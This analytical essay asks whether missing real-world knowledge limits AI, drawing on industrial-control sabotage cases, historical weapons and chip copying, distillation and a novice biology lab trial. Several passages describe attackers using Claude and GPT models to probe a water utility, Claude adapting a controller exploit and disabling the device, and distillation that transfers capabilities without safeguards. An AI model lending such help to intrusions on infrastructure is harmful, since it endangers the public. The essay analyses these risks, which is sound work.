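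Better sample efficiency would change the scaling law. Its constants describe the training methods of 2022, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that future methods should aim for higher exponents. Raising b from 0.28 to 0.35 with everything else fixed would cut the data term at one billion tokens from 1.24 to 0.29, a bigger gain than ten times more data would give. This calculation is generous because the constants tend to change together. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit has a higher exponent than the original, but its B is five times as large.

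Forethought suggests four ways to make AI learn from less real-world data: better training from scratch, better learning from the prompt, synthetic data (examples that an AI system generates itself), and entirely new approaches. It is unsure that training from scratch will reach human efficiency, and says nobody knows how much its efficiency has improved in language models so far. It has more confidence in learning from the prompt, which is already far more efficient than training from scratch. It thinks a big improvement would require models to store what they learn on the job as internal "thoughts" instead of words.

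Synthetic data can help a model learn more from a real example. A model shown one repair could generate 1,000 variations and train on them. But the variations reflect what the model has already learned about repairs, so they will repeat its mistakes unless something checks them. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human data. Synthetic data reduces the number of real examples needed when a few are available, but it is doubtful that it works without any.

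Computation can replace much of the data that current methods need, and it will probably be able to replace more in the future. But a fact that nothing else implies still has to be observed at least once. In the furnace example, a future system might need a week beside the operator instead of thousands of recorded shifts. That would make it practical to close many gaps that nobody would bother with today.

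None of these studies measured whether newer models need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar job, the trend the argument for general progress depends on. A test like the Kalamang one could measure this if researchers gave successive models the same material and recorded how many example sentences each needed to reach a fixed score. They would need a fresh subject every time. A Kalamang dictionary is now online, so a newer model may translate better only because the dictionary was in its training data.

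## Have attackers supplied the knowledge? Industrial control systems

Biologists gave their protein structures away, and OpenAI paid former bankers to write down how they work. The staff of a power station won't share their knowledge with someone who wants to wreck it, so an attacker has to steal that knowledge or work it out. Attacks on industrial control systems therefore test whether investment by adversaries closes knowledge gaps when the owners of the knowledge refuse to help. Some attackers now use AI, so these attacks also give some evidence of how much of that knowledge they can get from a general model.

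### Why network access is not enough

Suppose an intruder gains control of a pump at a water-treatment plant. Switching it off is easy, but an alarm sounds, an operator switches it back on, and nobody in the town notices because the storage tank holds eight hours of water. To cause lasting damage, the intruder would need to know how the pump breaks, which safety devices would prevent that, and what the operators would see and do. The intruder could learn how pumps break from a textbook, but not which safety devices this plant has or how its night shift responds to an alarm.

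Help Net Security says process engineering is the scarce skill in such attacks, since sending commands to a controller has been easy for years. It compares two attacks on Israeli targets described in *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the security company Kaspersky's industrial team.

An intruder at a food producer changed the settings of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide reached the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week fitting compressors of a different type and reworking much of the system around them. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, blames Cyber Isnaad Front, a group it describes as directed by the Iranian state. Kaspersky ICS CERT had not expected attackers to understand modern refrigeration and its safety weaknesses so well. In another intrusion,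 the group altered operating limits and alarms, which would have spoiled the products if employees had not noticed.

The other attack never got that far. The security company Darktrace analyzed ZionSiphon, a malicious program designed to sabotage water-treatment and desalination plants by raising chlorine levels and water pressure. The program first checks whether it is on an Israeli network, but a mistake in that check makes it delete itself. Much of its code for communicating with controllers is also unfinished.

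Domain knowledge doesn't account for the whole difference between the two outcomes, although Help Net Security concludes that it does. ZionSiphon deletes itself because of a programming mistake that its developers could have found by testing, even if they knew nothing about desalination. They evidently knew something about it, since the program looks for files that desalination plants use. Kaspersky ICS CERT attributes the crude result to carelessness and immaturity. The refrigeration attack is better evidence that process knowledge matters, because someone without it would probably have caused only a nuisance. But nobody has published how the attackers learned refrigeration. They might have recruited an engineer, stolen a manual or asked a language model.

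### What an attacker gains by learning

An attacker has a reason to study machinery only if sabotage is worth more than the easier attacks. Let B be the attacker's gain from sabotaging one plant, E the gain from the best easy attack on the same plant after its costs, n the number of plants where the same knowledge works, and K the cost of acquiring it. Learning pays if

n(B − E) > K.

In the earlier example, sabotage was worth 10 units, learning how to do it took 6, and the office attack left a gain of 9. Learning would therefore be worthwhile only if the same knowledge worked at seven or more plants.

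Each of the three reasons to expect investment affects one variable in this inequality. A state that wants to stop its enemy's factories has a high B. Cheap copying raises n, at least for knowledge about equipment that many plants share. General AI models lower K, because AI companies have already paid to train them and an attacker pays only to use them.

However, if B is smaller than E, no fall in K is enough. Most criminals are probably in this position. A gang that wants a ransom gains nothing extra by destroying a compressor, and the victim may then have less money to pay with. Free knowledge from a model would matter most to those who want physical damage but lack the resources to study for it, such as politically motivated hackers and poorer states, because they are the most likely to be held back by K.

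Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is already a large business. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that the security company Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups that hit more than 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 groups the year before. Kaspersky's *Q2 2026 saw a rise in ransomware targeting Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that the share of industrial computers targeted by ransomware rose in almost every region in the second quarter of 2026. But the share on which Kaspersky blocked malicious software of any kind fell to its lowest level since 2022.

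Victims publicly confirmed 163 incidents in that quarter, which Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) lists. Several attacks in the overview, some of them from the year before, affected physical operations without any sign that the attackers had studied the machinery:

| Target | What the attackers had | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mackay Sugar, Australia | Access to part of the company's office network | Milling stopped, and all three mills were running again 16 days later |
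| High-speed railway, Taiwan | Radio settings, some of them from an accomplice | Four trains stopped for 48 minutes |
| Fuel-tank gauges, United States | An internet connection to gauges with no password | False fuel readings, but no physical damage |
| Water plant in Minot, North Dakota | Ransomware on a control server | Staff worked by hand for about 16 hours, and the water stayed safe |
| Water plants in five Polish towns | Access to control systems at some of the plants | Altered equipment settings, which put the supply at risk |

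The attack on Mackay Sugar disrupted production for longer than the destroyed compressors did. The attackers didn't need to know how a sugar mill works, because the company could not manage its cane deliveries without its computers. The Taiwanese attacker, a student, needed some inside information, but the operator had apparently not changed its radio settings in 19 years. Evgeny Goncharov, head of Kaspersky ICS CERT, says in Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector* that attackers have realised that targeting industrial systems is "not rocket science".

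These attackers stopped equipment or falsified what operators saw, but did not destroy any machinery. That is enough for someone who wants a ransom or publicity. Many water plants may also remain easy to attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT notes that water utilities are often small businesses with little money for security. In 2023 a group of US states and water associations persuaded a court to block compulsory security audits. As long as such plants are badly protected, E stays high and few attackers have a reason to learn more.

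### States that paid, and kept what they learned

At least one state seems to have paid for deep knowledge of a target more than 20 years ago. *fast16* (2026), from the security company SentinelOne's research group, SentinelLABS, describes a sabotage program whose main components date from 2005. The program spread through a network and slightly altered the results of engineering software, so that researchers would get wrong answers without any sign of a fault. SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for likely targets and found fewer than ten files that clearly matched, most of them specialised tools for civil engineering or physics.

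The security company Symantec later found that the program interferes only with simulations of conditions like those inside a detonating nuclear weapon. Its developers therefore understood both weapons physics and the software that weapons researchers used. They also adapted the program to further versions of that software, which suggests to Kaspersky ICS CERT that somebody was using it. SentinelLABS thinks the developers were experienced engineers in a well-funded, long-running programme, because the code shows old-fashioned habits. The security writer Bruce Schneier considers the program almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, for use against Iran (*Fast16 Malware*, 2026).

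The better-known Stuxnet, a program that aimed to destroy Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, came at least five years later (The Hacker News, 2026). Its attackers had to know what would destroy a centrifuge as well as how to control its computer. Kaspersky ICS CERT uses Stuxnet as its benchmark for how deeply attackers can immerse themselves in a target's field, and thinks fast16 came close.

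These cases are good evidence that states will pay for knowledge they cannot buy openly, but they count against the idea that the knowledge then spreads quickly. The name fast16 became public only in 2017, when leaked files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed it among programs the agency's hackers were to recognise and mostly leave alone. One of fast16's main files had been in a public malware collection for almost a decade before SentinelLABS explained it, and hardly any security product had flagged it. ZionSiphon is a much simpler program, and its developers could not finish it.

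Even a stolen copy of fast16 would be of little use today. Part of it cannot run on Windows 7 or later, and it affects only certain engineering programs from the 2000s. Its developers understood nuclear physics, which has not gone out of date, but they encoded that knowledge as changes to particular software. The knowledge gap had closed for one attacker by about 2005 but was still open for most others in 2026.

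More recent state activity suggests that attackers still put effort into acquiring site-specific knowledge. In 2025 Dragos saw several state-aligned groups mapping control loops, according to Help Net Security. A control loop is the chain from a sensor, through a controller, to the valve or motor it adjusts. The groups identified engineers' computers and copied configuration and alarm files, which can show how a process behaves and what would disturb it.

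From March to July 2025, a group that Dragos calls Kamacite scanned industrial devices in the United States that were reachable from the internet. It looked for operators' screens, motor drives, meters and the gateways that connect them, which together make up a whole control loop. Dragos found no evidence that the group broke into any of them during the scanning. Another group, Sylvanite, breaks into industrial companies and passes the access to others, who can then spend their time studying the machinery.

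This is real effort, but mapping a plant does not prove that the attacker understands it well enough to damage it. States that have the knowledge don't always use it. Dragos links a group it calls Electrum to the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016. In 2025 the same group attacked eight Ukrainian internet providers, and Dragos connects it, with moderate confidence, to a program that destroys files. Erasing data was presumably good enough for the purpose, or quicker to arrange. In such cases the attacker's aims make sabotaging industrial systems less valuable, and better AI would not necessarily change that.

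### What AI has added so far

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines the intrusion at Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts that the models wrote. The attacker had not set out to reach industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it.

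The attacker asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Within hours, Claude identified a server that connected the office to industrial systems as an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and worked out a possible way in. The attempt to get past the server's password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial network.

Help Net Security sees this as the point where the knowledge gap starts to close, because the model supplied the knowledge whose scarcity had kept such attacks rare. Dragos concludes more cautiously that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but do make those systems more visible to someone already inside an office network.

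Dragos's reading fits the evidence better. Anyone can learn what an industrial gateway does from the manufacturer's published documentation. Knowledge of which pumps keep Monterrey supplied, and what would damage them, is specific to the site, and the attack failed before anyone needed it. Claude's contribution still mattered, because it gave an attacker who was only looking for data a reason to try something more dangerous. Claude lowered K for the part of the knowledge that was already written down.

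In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a campaign against a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. Their *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says the attackers use AI to write scripts from public information about the controllers, and disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies believe this greatly reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. They do not name the attackers.

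The agencies think the attackers are probably still preparing. They are testing their methods on particular controller models and reading data from the controllers to understand each facility, so that they can disrupt it later. AI makes it easy to learn how a Siemens controller works, and that knowledge is useful at every plant that has one, so n is large. But attackers still have to learn what the controller does at a given factory from the factory itself.

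A break-in can supply some of that site-specific knowledge. In the equation T = t₀ + N/r, r is the rate at which examples reach the learner, and it stays at zero while a plant keeps everyone out. An intruder who can read the controllers raises r. A capable model would learn a lot about the plant from its settings and control programs, but little about its unrecorded habits.

*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions two weeks earlier, allegedly by Iranian attackers. Brian Proctor, whose company Frenos tests the security of industrial systems, says in the article that time has replaced expertise as the barrier, and that causing a physical effect takes little effort once the reconnaissance is complete. He is probably right about stopping a process, but destroying equipment while operators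 try to save it may still take engineering knowledge that reconnaissance doesn't provide.

The security company Forescout tried to measure how much work AI can take over. Its researchers had a working attack on one model of controller and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They gave Claude the earlier attack, the second controller's software and a real controller to test on.

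Claude crashed the new controller but had much more trouble making it run code of the researchers' choosing. It followed false leads, and in several sessions it filled its context window (the text it can consider at one time). The researchers then switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.6, with a context window five times as large. They also told it to ask for help when unsure and showed it where in the software the flaw was.

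The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in tokens. That cost excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' time. Once Claude had identified why its attempts kept failing, it produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes. Forescout then asked for a more capable tool, and one of Claude's tests permanently disabled the controller. Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and would not have disabled the controller.

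The result does not show which input Claude lacked. Forescout changed the model, the context window and the information from the expert at about the same time, without testing each change separately. Claude may have needed both more room to work through the software and a person to tell it where to look. Forescout was studying whether the attack was feasible, so it had no particular reason to run the controls needed to identify what was missing.

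The cost would matter less to an attacker with many targets. If 1,000 exposed controllers ran exactly the same software, $535.74 would come to about 54 cents each. But everything Claude learned in the experiment was about the controller. If the controller had been running a furnace, neither Claude nor the researchers would have learned anything about the furnace.

### Will models absorb what plants know?

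Kaspersky ICS CERT expects that AI will soon enable ordinary attackers to match the teams behind programs like fast16. Industrial companies are using AI models, including publicly available ones, for more and more tasks. In its view, the models are accumulating domain knowledge in the process, and attackers will certainly exploit it one day. This forecast is compatible with Dragos's findings in Monterrey, which describe what current models contribute to real intrusions.

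The forecast is weakest on how the knowledge would get into a model that attackers can use. When an engineer asks a model about a faulty valve, the model's parameters stay the same. The model could learn from the conversation only if the developer used it in later training, and as Forethought noted, developers often promise business customers that they won't. Some engineers probably use personal accounts without that protection. Even then, a model trained on trillions of tokens may learn little from one conversation about one plant, since models are poor at learning facts that appear only a few times.

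An intruder could get the knowledge more directly by stealing a company's conversations with an AI model, or by giving a model stolen plans and asking it to explain them. If companies train private models on their own operations, as Foody recommends, an attacker could steal the model. A plant's knowledge is hard to steal while it is spread among 20 operators, but an attacker can copy a file containing part of it in minutes. A company that closes the gap for its own benefit may therefore make it easier for attackers to do the same.

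In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2026) doubts that AI will help the most capable attackers much. He distinguishes efficiency (doing more with less effort) from effectiveness (reliably achieving the intended result). He argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that current models are much better at detection than at deception. Ambitious operations need originality, so a state that automates them may make its attacks easier to detect and more likely to fail.

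He cites an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic reported in 2025. AI carried out 80–90% of the tasks against about 30 targets, but only a few of the attacks succeeded. In Mexico, the attackers needed more than 1,000 prompts and took 150 gigabytes of data. A month earlier, a hacker group using traditional methods had taken more than 15 times as much from the Mexican government. Since then, TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) has found state-aligned groups using AI in more stages of their intrusions, but this doesn't show that the attacks work better.

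These examples are about stealing data, which takes little knowledge of machinery, so they are weak evidence about sabotage. Deception also matters less when a controller is on the internet with no password. If an attacker has already broken in but does not understand refrigeration, a good explanation would make the attack more effective, not just more efficient. Maschmeyer does expect AI to help less capable attackers and to leave poorly defended organisations more vulnerable. His argument is therefore more reassuring for a large power company than for a small water utility.

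The public record may also leave out the most capable attacks. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks have monitoring that would reveal an intruder, according to Help Net Security. In 30% of the incidents it handled in 2025, the investigation began because staff noticed something odd, and often nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an attacker was responsible. A state that wants to save a capability for wartime has reason to hide it, and fast16 stayed unexplained for two decades. But most of the published assessments come from companies that sell protection and benefit from frightening cases. Dragos deserves some credit for playing down AI's role.

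### Why finishing Cooling Tower does not settle the question

Researchers can watch every attempt in a simulation, including the failures. Results from the industrial simulation Cooling Tower look like a knowledge gap closing rapidly. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, and in May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

But in April the model got stuck in the office-computing sections, as AISI explained at the time, so its failure was almost no evidence of how it would do in the industrial part. The earlier checkpoint might already have been able to complete that part in 60% of the attempts that reached it. If the newer checkpoint was no better at that part but reached it in half of its attempts, it would succeed overall 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6) without any new industrial knowledge.

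The newer checkpoint may instead have learned a lot about industrial equipment that the earlier one did not know. AISI does not say what changed between the two. The sample is also small. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

The May result shows that the model had enough knowledge of industrial equipment, or could find enough during the attempt, to finish this simulation. That is evidence against the idea that a lack of published industrial knowledge still makes such attacks impossible for AI. It is much weaker evidence about real plants, because a simulation leaves out whatever its builders did not know, and the simulated attacker starts with access.

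AISI could test whether missing industrial knowledge was ever the obstacle by starting both checkpoints in the industrial part with the same token budget. Half of the attempts would include a manual for the simulated plant, and the other half an irrelevant document of the same length. If the earlier checkpoint did as well as the newer one when neither had the manual, the obstacle in April was the office network. If the earlier checkpoint did badly without the manual but well with it, the obstacle was missing knowledge, and the newer checkpoint's score without the manual would show how much of that gap had closed.

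## How much know-how can a determined rival buy?

Most attackers of industrial plants have spent little on learning how the machinery works, so their results don't show what a large budget could achieve. States have spent far more on copying each other's bombs, aircraft and chipmaking machines. The owners tried to keep the know-how secret, and historians and journalists have since estimated how long the copying took.

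### A stolen bomb design

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the laboratory was about to test. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet designers set out to copy it. Although Stalin gave the work top priority and the Soviet Union had some of the best physicists in Europe, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, and was tested in 1949.

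In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the same two social scientists argue that documents are not enough to build nuclear weapons because part of the knowledge exists only in people who have built them. If those people died without successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays that includes the study, reports that the physicists who planned Los Alamos expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the plutonium. Their first plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because engineering problems that had looked trivial proved hard. The book also reports that designers at the American laboratories in the 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines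 but insisted that these did not replace judgement. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield was within 25% of it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds that an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to become a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

The history of other countries' programmes is harder to interpret:

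| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier design? | Had people who had worked on one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No sign of it | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No sign of it | No |

How many years a follower needs depends on industrial effort and politics as well as know-how. Britain should have been the quickest follower if missing skill had been the main cause of delay, because it had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory. But its ministries were slow to release skilled staff, and it had less money for producing plutonium.

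The work the copiers had to repeat is better evidence. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled that Fuchs's information hardly reduced the number of experiments. His team had to repeat the same calculations and tests, although the stolen design gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. The British could list the bomb's components but did not know how to make several of them. They had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for their whole atomic energy programme, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

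A capable team can recreate this skill without learning it from someone who already has it, though doing so takes time and staff. The first Soviet, French and Chinese tests all seem to have worked, although none of those programmes had anyone who had designed a bomb before. Even a team with every document can fail if it departs from what the documents describe. Livermore, a second American laboratory, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but it deliberately chose an unfamiliar design, and its first two tests failed.

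Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. Pakistan is an example. According to American officials, China gave it a proven bomb design, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master the technology. Designing a bomb on paper is apparently much easier. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret experiment in which Livermore gave three young physicists that task and allowed them to use only unclassified sources. Livermore chose them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They produced a credible design but never had to build it.

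### Aircraft and the limits of theft

Copying may have become harder since then. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares two attempts to catch up with a leading military power. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, in about three years. China has been trying to match American stealth fighters for much longer. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, at first with Russian engines.

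Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Washington Post that many officials' fears of theft quickly closing this gap were exaggerated. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, had warned that cyber espionage could bring about the greatest transfer of wealth in history. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money, and that this complexity outweighs the advantages a copier gets from global trade and easier communication.

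Software is one example of this complexity. A War on the Rocks article mentions an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code, which it describes as relatively small. A modern fighter has millions of lines, so at that rate each million would contain about 5,900 defects, some of which could ruin a mission. A country that stole the finished program would also get most of the corrections. But if it cannot buy the same engine or radar, it has to adapt the program to its own, and each change can introduce new defects that the stolen files do not explain.

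This explains why theft leaves a lot of work to do, but theft may still save time. Nobody knows how long the J-20 would have taken without stolen data. Gilli and Gilli chose one of the most complicated products in existence and counted a copy as a success only if it equalled the original. A state that only wants an aircraft good enough to threaten its neighbours may reach its goal much earlier. Gilli and Gilli's evidence is also eight years old, and China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20.

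### Hiring the people who know

A rival can try to buy know-how by hiring the people who have it. China has done this on a large scale to make its own extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on computer chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. They cost around $250 million each, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, six years into a government programme that involves thousands of engineers. Former ASML engineers built it, some working under false names. From 2019, China offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, plus help with buying a home. One recruit had been ASML's head of light-source technology. Two people familiar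 with the project told Reuters that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

The programme also trains new experts. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from ASML's machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. The footage resembles the recordings that Forethought imagines AI developers buying, except that the people on camera are still learning.

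The prototype produces EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If the 2030 estimate is right, China will have made the same step in five years, with the advantage of knowing it is possible.

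The recruits have not been able to supply the optics. EUV light doesn't pass through ordinary lenses, so the machines need extremely precise mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes them for ASML, and each takes months to produce. An engineer who knows how a mirror should perform may not know how Zeiss polishes it. The Shenzhen team has struggled to get comparable mirrors, and its machine is many times larger than ASML's. The machine contains parts from old ASML machines and, according to two of Reuters' sources, components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

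Outside experts are less optimistic than people inside the project. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that they doubt China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade. They were responding to a separate prototype from a start-up called Langdao Silex, which claims its light source produces more than 15 watts. That is about 3% of the roughly 500 watts a commercial machine needs, according to the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Even 3% may be too high, because the company seems to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML measures what is left after the mirrors have collected it (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). ASML's early equipment delivered about 10 watts in 2007, 12 years before the first commercial chips made with EUV.

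*На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports that another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026 to improve its own EUV light source. Its founder says the prototype is already useful for inspecting chips, which is less demanding than printing them. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo that publicising prototypes helps state-backed projects attract funds. That is a reason to discount the companies' own forecasts.

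Progress on the previous generation of machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light, gives some idea of how reliable these announcements are. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that mass production has begun and that major Chinese chipmakers should receive machines in 2026. But Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) reports that the flagship Chinese machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. China may have learned to assemble and run such a machine without learning to make the lenses, which are its most difficult part.

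After six years of heavy spending, informed people still disagree by at least six years about the finishing date, even though they have a working prototype to examine and one successful project to compare it with. Forecasters would have neither a prototype nor a comparable success for most gaps in what AI systems know.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

An AI developer that wants to catch up with a competitor has an easier task, because it can query the product it wants to copy. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models. It is called adversarial distillation when a rival does it on an industrial scale, in violation of the terms of service set by the teacher's developer.

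Meserole (2026) runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, he told a committee of the US Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. He warned that foreign rivals can use distillation to speed up their AI development, and that anyone can misuse a distilled model once its developer releases it openly.

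He gave no figures, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures show how hard the developers tried, but measuring how much their models improved would require a comparison with the same models trained without Claude's answers. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

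The delay before rivals catch up is easier to measure than its cause. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

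The short lag applies only to the best open-weight models. On The Last Ones network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the strongest model even when it was new. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI does not attribute the short lag to distillation, and the developers of open-weight models also read published research and do their own research.

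A 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A rival half a year behind may therefore be able to make many more attempts for the same money.

Distillation can spread only what the teacher knows. Let F be a fact, T the teacher, O its outputs and S a student that learns about F only from those outputs. If I(F; X) is the amount of information that X contains about F, then

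I(F; S) ≤ I(F; O) ≤ I(F; T).

A student model can't get more information about a fact from a teacher model's outputs than the teacher has. If no model has any information about which valve the night shift closes at a water-treatment plant, then I(F; T), the teacher's information about that fact, is zero, and 16 million questions will not reveal it. Distillation can therefore close a gap for other developers only after somebody has closed it for the first model.

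The limit does not apply to a student that has other ways to learn. For example, if a student model always fails at a programming task, training it on a teacher's solutions might raise its success rate to the few per cent it needs to learn from practice. Practice with an automatic grader could then take it beyond the teacher. In fields without such graders, the student will probably stay behind.

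### Can a model teach laboratory skills?

Even if models spread quickly, a person who has one may not be able to do what it describes. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in biology, where they worry that AI could help people make weapons.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that materials and scientific information are the easier things to acquire, and that success depends on specialists who work together for years and managers who help them share what they learn. In her view, secrecy makes both harder because it separates the teams. Reuters' sources describe the same isolation among Huawei's chip engineers. Ouagrham-Gormley examined state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, and Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands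 of people and did produce biological weapons, while Aum's attempts failed.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organisation, think that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier and so understate the risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argue that people can put the important steps into words, and that AI models available in 2024 could already explain them. They also point out that people without formal training have taught themselves dangerous technical work, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. But a single success is weak evidence of how often beginners succeed, because those who fail rarely become known.

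*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the question directly by giving 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The participants had to work out how to do five tasks from a statement of the goal, and nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use.

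Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

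The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the trial's actual success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 30 of 100 novices would succeed at some task without AI, about 43 would succeed with it, but the true number might be as low as 22 or as high as 79. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less convincing than one planned in advance. The 1.4 also shouldn't be multiplied by itself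 for each step of a longer project, because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others. Their estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3, with a similarly wide interval.

The individual tasks are more informative about tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, which students normally learn from a mentor. Experts expected novices to find it hard, but 55% of the internet group succeeded. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, about six days sooner on average. This supports Brent and McKelvey, since most beginners learned a supposedly tacit skill in eight weeks without a teacher.

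Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like even if the person who made it could not describe them. Knowledge that nobody can write down may therefore be easy to copy if somebody has filmed it.

Assembling DNA went badly for a different reason. Participants had to choose the right fragments and chemicals from a list, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the correct ones. The correct choices can be written down, so these failures are little evidence about tacit knowledge. They are also the kind of mistake that newer models are most likely to avoid.

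The main reason not to rely on these results today is that the models are out of date. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Better models and more practised users could each raise the benefit. There seems to be no laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models yet, although models already outscore experts on written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

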